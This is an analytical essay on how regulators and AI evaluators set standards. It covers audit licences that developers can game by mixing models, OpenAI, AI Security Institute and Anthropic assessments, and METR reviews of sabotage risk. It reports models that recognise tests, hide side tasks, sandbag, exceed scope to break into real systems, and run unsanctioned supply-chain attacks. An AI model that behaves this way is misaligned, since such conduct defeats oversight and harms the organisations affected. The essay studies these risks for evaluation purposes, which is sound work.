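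Suppose a rule sets a pass mark on some score. Every pass mark is enforceable if and only if a mixture of two models never scores higher than the better of the two (*quasi-convexity*) and the score satisfies a technical condition that keeps the forbidden set closed. An average over test results always meets both conditions.

### Mixing over many samples

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the coin-toss trick on a test with three possible results. The regulator prohibits three distributions, which give the results probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in different orders. A developer with a model for each distribution picks one of the models at random for every query, so each result has a probability of one third.

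A naive regulator compares the developer's record with the prohibited distributions one at a time. It divides the probability of the record if all results are equally likely by its probability under the best-fitting prohibited distribution. The payout is the fee multiplied by this ratio. After one result, the ratio is (1/3)/0.35, or about 0.95, whichever result occurs, so the developer loses about 5% of the fee.

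Mixing is profitable only over a long record. The mixture fits a balanced record slightly better than any prohibited distribution does, and the logarithm of the ratio eventually grows by about 0.0026 per result. The average payout exceeds the fee only after several hundred results. After 2,000 results, a typical payout is around six times the fee, although it varies widely.

A regulator who compares the record with every mixture of the three distributions never pays out more than the fee, because those mixtures include the developer's. The prohibition has to cover making a new random choice at every query, because developers could still profit from the trick if it covered only a single random choice for the whole audit.

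### Birds and fairness

The other experiments used licences built as bets, as e-values are. One used *Waterbirds*, a standard image set in which a model must distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to exclude models that do this. Singh and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way and another by a method that protects its accuracy on the rarer combinations of bird and background. The forbidden set contained every mixture of the ordinary model with random guessing.

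The fee was 15 and the cap 250. The regulator used the first 300 samples to find the forbidden distribution closest to the developer's model. After that, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. Nearly all the difference came from birds on the "wrong" background. These make up half the test images but only 5% of the training images, so a regulator testing on data like the training set would have needed far more samples. The forbidden set was also built from the model it was meant to catch, so the result does not show whether the regulator would have stopped another model that relied on backgrounds in a different way.

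In the fairness experiment, the regulator required two groups' rates of favourable decisions to differ by less than 60 percentage points. Nobody listed the distributions that this rule forbids. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the developer bet money that the model would treat them alike, at odds that would let the developer break even if the model treated 60% of pairs differently. Singh and colleagues simulated models that gave favourable decisions to 10% of one group and varied the rate for the other.

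| True gap between the groups | Pairs treated differently | Pairs needed to double the money at the best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 50% | 34 |
| 45 points | 54% | 94 |
| 50 points | 58% | about 840 |
| 60 points | 66% | Never |

Developers whose models had gaps of 45 points or less took part. Those with gaps of 50 points complied with the rule but stayed out because the bet barely favoured them. If the gap is between 52.5 and 60 points, the model complies but its developer faces a losing bet, since chance makes some pairs differ even when a model is fair.

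The strictness can help when a developer mixes models at random. A rule on the size of the gap in either direction is not convex, because a coin toss between a model that favours one group by 70 points and a model that favours the other by 70 produces no gap. If the developer tosses once per pair, the service still treats the two applicants differently in 74% of pairs, and the bet loses money. If the developer tosses separately for each applicant, that figure falls to 49.5% and the service passes, so the protection still depends on which mixtures the evidence can reveal.

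### Checklists

Safety rules usually have several requirements, and a model is non-compliant if it fails any of them. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 80% of harmful requests and answer more than 80% of harmless ones. Singh and colleagues point out that even if each requirement is enforceable alone, the checklist usually isn't, because its forbidden set is a union of convex sets.

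| Service | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 75% | Fails |
| Model B | 75% | 99% | Fails |
| Coin toss between A and B for each request | 87% | 87% | Passes |

On a chart of the two scores, the compliant models occupy a square in the top corner. The forbidden region is the L-shape around it, and a straight line from one arm of the L to the other can cross the square. The averages in the last row are accurate, but the service still uses model B. Someone who finds a harmful request that B always answers and A always refuses has a 50% chance of success on each attempt and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

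The regulator can prevent this by forbidding the whole convex hull, but that also excludes some compliant developers. In this example, where each request tests only one requirement, the hull contains every model whose two shortfalls from 100% add up to 20 points or more. A model that scores 88% on both requirements would be excluded, and a model with equal scores would need more than 90% on each. With ten requirements, each with a pass mark of 80%, a model with equal scores would need more than 98% on every one. An evaluator with a long threat model may find that almost no developer can qualify.

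Singh and colleagues propose replacing the checklist with an enforceable score, such as a weighted average. An average pass mark of 80% would openly admit models A and B. A mark of 90% would amount to forbidding the hull. The regulator therefore has to decide whether strength on one requirement may make up for weakness on another, a safety question that can't be settled using the theorem.

### The two roles of convexity

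The distributions at which a menu of contracts isn't worth accepting always form a convex set. This prevented the evaluator from screening experts, but it allows the regulator to deter bad models. The set is convex because, for someone who knows the true distribution, the best average payment on any menu is the largest of several linear functions of that distribution, and is therefore a convex function of it.

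Singh and colleagues' regulator has to keep out the forbidden distributions and no others, so they must form a convex set. Babaioff and colleagues' evaluator has to pay every expert who might be informed and still leave a mixture of distributions at which nobody gains, so that mixture must lie outside the set of distributions that experts might know. With chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, a contract can attract people who know that the chance is 10% or 90% while losing money for someone who thinks it is 50%, but no contract can attract only the person at 50%. Olszewski and Sandroni require the contract to pay at every distribution, which leaves no mixture that would deter an uninformed expert.

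### Developers who do not follow the model

All these guarantees depend on developers comparing average profit with the fee. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may be risk-averse, reason imperfectly or coordinate with each other. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) reports that Shi and colleagues have extended such tests to agents who care about risk, and warns against treating an agent's utility, decision to enter and private information as interchangeable.

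In the audit example, a company that would collapse without a release might value it at 20 instead of 10. A 20% chance of passing is then worth 4, so a fee of 3 no longer deters the company from submitting an unsafe model. A fee of 8.4 would, but a fee that high can also deter developers with sound models if the audit makes mistakes. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of sound models, a developer who valued release at 10 and was certain its model was sound would expect only 8 and stay away. The regulator must also charge for every attempt. If an unsafe model could try five times for one fee, with an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it would pass at least once with probability 67%. Singh and colleagues add that such schemes may raise the cost of entering the market and so favour large, established companies.

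The theorem also assumes that test results are honest samples of the model's behaviour. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), for example, agents can decide whether to take part but cannot alter the outcome of a test. This is a strong assumption where applicants produce the evidence themselves, as drug companies do in their own trials. Bates and colleagues built a framework for that case, which *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) develops further. In it, the agent generates the data from a distribution that the regulator doesn't know. An AI developer able to recognise the regulator's queries could send them to a compliant model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. A model that recognises tests can have the same effect without the developer's help. If either lowered the detection rate to 40%, an unsafe model would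 pass 60% of the time, and applying would be worth 6, twice the fee of 3.

Spot checks with penalties can discourage false reports. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) apply a worst-case standard to how agents respond, by assuming they settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, an honest claim pays 1, while a false one pays 2 but costs 4 if the auditor checks it. If the auditor checks 25% of the higher claims, lying and honesty are equally profitable, so the worst-case assumption is that agents lie. The auditor therefore has to check slightly more than 25%, but no rate is optimal because a lower one that is still above 25% always costs less. Das and colleagues also prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits never leave the auditor worse off. But a penalty requires the auditor to discover the truth eventually, which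 is easier for a false statement about income than for a hidden disposition.

The most important assumption for AI safety is that the regulator can state the requirement in terms of test results. Singh and colleagues define a developer's type as the model's evidence distribution, so a model that produces compliant evidence is compliant by definition. They warn that a badly chosen forbidden set could make a weak standard look legitimate. If an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one in every test, each licence is worth the same to both models' developers, so any fee that deters one also deters the other.

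## Which standard evaluators use in practice

Evaluators who publish their work rarely name a decision rule, but one can usually be inferred from their test conditions and how they describe risk. In 2025 and 2026, they mostly assumed the worst about what a model could do, then judged how likely it was to do it.

### Hacking tests with the safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security than the institute's first company network and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra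 succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Several conditions favoured the attacker in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The abstract warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

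In a test like this, an evaluator learns more from a failed attack than from a successful one. If every condition is at least as easy for the attacker as in real use, the success rate in the test is an upper limit on the rate in real use, so a rate near zero would be reassuring. Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a rate of at least 78% in the test, but the rate in public use could still be almost anything.

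GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are only partly reassuring, because not every test condition was easy. A criminal could aim a model at a weaker network or guide it by hand, and this test covered neither.

Estimating the danger in public use also requires knowing how often the safeguards fail. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But one answered request is not a completed intrusion, so neither this figure nor the 12 successes gives the risk of a real attack.

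Organisations that might be attacked have a better reason to accept the result as reported, since they can't choose which models their attackers use. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told such organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The way a tester counts successes can also build in a worst-case assumption. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once". For longer scenarios, Irregular gave an average success rate, which rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular rates as Elite. A model with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Counting whether a model ever succeeds therefore suits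 cases where an attacker can keep retrying, while the average rate suits cases where the attacker gets a single chance.

### Retraining an open model as an attacker would

Safeguards offer less protection when a developer releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers retrained the model as an attacker might, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

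The retrained versions of gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the capability level OpenAI calls High. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

The study assumes the worst about the attacker's intentions, which makes sense because an attacker can retrain the model to behave as they choose. A model that refuses every harmful request before release may refuse none after retraining. But this kind of experiment can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the experimenters achieved. Their result is an upper limit only if no attacker ever does better than OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights if one does.

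OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defends that step by citing the company's "field-leading training stack", and limits the test to a "reasonable range" of modifications that a malicious party could feasibly make. Deciding what is feasible is a judgement of probability, much like choosing 30% as the top of a range of priors.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models. On most biology evaluations, at least one of them already scored as high or nearly as high, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have prevented little harm. This is a good argument about a single release, but it weakens if every developer uses it, because ten successive releases that each raised some measure of danger by 3% would together raise it by 34%.

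Tests of a closed model with its safeguards off may also show what people will be able to do with an open-weight model some months later. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured narrower gaps. However, it cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

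### How Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely

The approach changes when the danger comes from the model's own aims. Anthropic has published a series of reports on *sabotage*, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The pilot was a practice exercise, since Anthropic's Opus 4 model had not crossed the capability threshold that would have made such a report part of the company's safety policy (Anthropic, 2025).

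Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, was the first report that the company published under the third version of that policy. Its case for Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a Bayesian calculation in words:

1. *The prior.* Anthropic's current training is "relatively unlikely" to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals, meaning harmful aims that the model pursues across many situations.
2. *The evidence.* Simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, pilot use and outside testing found no sign of such goals.
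3. *The detection rate.* The model is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment like this one.
4. *The posterior.* The chance that it has them is "very low".

Three arguments support the prior. First, Anthropic had widely deployed similar models, including Opus 4.5, and would have expected to see warning signs if any had pursued such goals. Second, its training tasks seemed too narrow to reward seeking power. To check, the company had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives. No score exceeded 18, excluding a few environments where the grader failed. Third, Anthropic's researchers had found it hard to create coherently misaligned models even on purpose.

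The first support is the strongest because it is a record of comparable models, but Anthropic acknowledges its limits. It applies only while each new model resembles the last in training and ability. A model could also avoid any risk of being caught and behave well for many months after release. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely to happen without earlier, clumsier failures that would have given a warning.

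Anthropic applies a standard closer to worst-case for harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations. It knows of no way to rule out such behaviour, so it assumes that rare, undiscovered cases may exist and relies on monitoring and security to contain them. It judges the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic never converts these phrases into numbers. It concludes that its development and deployment of AI pass a "societal cost-benefit test", which is expected-value reasoning, but readers cannot check that conclusion without a probability and a loss. In the running example, the break-even probability is 4.8% if the loss is 20 and about one in a million if the loss is a million. A risk described as "very low" could be above or below the second figure.

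Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks the argument into smaller claims, each with its own verbal probability. These concern severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly and that nobody has noticed:

| Basis for the claim | How likely such misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately harmful training | Somewhat unlikely |
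| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All of these together | Very unlikely |

Whether the last row follows depends on how independent the four arguments are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Starting from even odds, four independent arguments of those strengths would lower the probability to about 1.8%. If they all depended on one shared assumption, the probability might fall no lower than 20%, the figure for the strongest argument alone. The break-even point of 4.8% lies between these two results.

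The arguments overlap because experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of new ones are both reassuring only if Anthropic could notice severe misalignment in the models concerned. Anthropic's first claim in the August report is therefore that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the skills they would need to evade its oversight.

### What outside reviewers doubted

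METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's detection rate. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

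Anthropic had reported a similar miss itself. A business simulation not meant to test alignment revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the company had not expected after its core assessment.

A doubt like this can reverse a decision even if nobody disputes the prior. In the running example, an evaluator with a 10% prior can act on a clean result only if the detection rate is above 55%.

METR also said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can legitimately use that evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. If a dangerous model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, the absence of one would lower the probability that the model was dangerous from 5% to 3.6%. A release that looked unjustified on the day would then look justified a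 month later. If a dangerous model would wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, weeks without an incident would not be evidence of safety.

METR found that the February report did not adequately support its verdict that a different risk, of AI rapidly automating research and development, was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks had been low. It also considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

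Some of these reviews provide stronger evidence than others. METR saw extensive private data for its August review of automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

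### When a capability test reveals disposition

A capability test sometimes also shows how a model will behave. In 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

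Anthropic had already found four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

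Claude models had four incidents in millions of transcripts but nine in 43 runs. The rates differ mostly because all 43 runs involved a model with hacking tools, a target and a live connection, while few of the millions of transcripts did. An average over ordinary use would therefore badly understate the risk of deploying the model as a hacking agent.

Results for OpenAI's models also depend on the scenario. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was far less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. The AI Security Institute found that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its software suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, so an evaluator who wants a single probability of misbehaviour has to decide how often each kind of situation will arise in use.

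### What the rules count as acceptable

Company frameworks mostly start with capability. Google's, for example, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The definition describes these scenarios but includes no probability of harm.

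The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Astra performed well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so the company began preparing its safeguards for a model with those capabilities. This is worst-case reasoning because it treats a possibility as true until someone rules it out. Under the same approach, METR's view that Anthropic had "plausibly" crossed a threshold would have been enough to act on, whereas an evaluator who acts only on the most probable reading could agree with METR and still not act.

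Under Anthropic's policy, risk reports estimate how much the company adds to the danger other developers already pose, and how much danger there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate addresses the objection that small increases from many developers can add up.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, combines several approaches. Developers who sign it analyse scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm in numbers or words, and define risk tiers mainly by capability. They must also leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.

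An evaluator can add a margin without adopting a worst-case rule. Suppose the evaluator in the running example halves the acceptable probability from 4.8% to 2.4%. A Bayesian who set the loss from an unsafe deployment at 41 instead of 20 would use the same limit. With a 10% prior, a clean result on the 80% audit leaves a 2.2% risk, so the evaluator would still deploy the model. With a 15% prior, the risk is 3.4%, so the evaluator would deploy only without the margin. A worst-case evaluator with priors up to 30% would withhold the model with or without the margin.

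### Whether the mixed standard is coherent

| Assessment | Assumes the worst about | Judges the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute on Zero Energy | Safeguards and defenders | Nothing; it reports a capability |
| OpenAI on gpt-oss | The attacker's intentions | Which modifications are feasible |
| OpenAI on Astra | Whether it has reached the Critical level | Whether the safeguards are adequate |
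| Anthropic on sabotage | Whether rare, situational misbehaviour exists | Dangerous goals, the ability to hide them, and containment |

Assuming the worst about a model's capability while using a single probability for its propensity is consistent as a decision rule. Let c be the probability that a model can cause some harm, and q the probability that it would if it could, so the risk is c × q. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, an evaluator who has a definite figure for q but knows only that c could be as high as 1 will act as though c were 1. If q is 4%, the risk is at most 4% and the evaluator in the running example deploys the model. If q is 10%, they withhold it, even though the true risk would be only 2% if c were 20%.

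Evaluators have good reasons to treat the two quantities differently. If a test with everything in the attacker's favour shows that a model cannot do the harm, they don't need to estimate q. For misuse, the worst case is often close to the expected one. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of attempting some attack, the probability that at least one tries is 63%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model's own disposition, because no attacker picks it from a million candidates. An evaluator who allowed for a 100% chance of bad intent could also never lower that figure after a clean test, a problem called belief inertia.

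The main argument against the mixed standard is that it applies caution to the wrong quantity. Testers can measure hacking skill directly, and a single success proves that the skill exists, but nobody has a comparable measurement of hidden aims. If ambiguity is the reason for caution, there is at least as much reason to use a range for q as for c. In the auditing games on sandbagging, a skilled team misjudged most of the models it examined, which suggests that the range should be wide.

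The two quantities are also connected, because hiding a bad disposition is itself a capability. Anthropic's case depends on its models lacking that capability. A Bayesian with a 10% prior that a model is unsafe can act on a clean result as long as few unsafe models can hide their aims. An evaluator who assumed the worst about hiding, as evaluators do about hacking, would learn nothing from that result.

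Anthropic has tested, under unfavourable conditions, part of a model's ability to hide misbehaviour. Its testers explicitly told Opus 4.6 to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and the model did this significantly better than its predecessors. Anthropic found the result concerning, but not enough to undermine its other conclusions. It therefore applies a stricter standard to a model's ability to do harm than to its ability to hide misbehaviour.

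Evidence about safeguards and disposition matters more as models improve. While GPT-5.6 Sol was failing on Zero Energy, the capability test alone gave some reassurance. Once a model succeeds in every run, assuming that it can hack is accurate but doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to release it. That decision then depends entirely on safeguards and disposition, for which the published assessments use phrases such as "very unlikely". An evaluator could apply the same caution there by reporting the highest prior probability of hidden misbehaviour and the lowest detection rate at which release would still be justified. Readers could then compare METR's doubts about sensitivity with a stated limit.
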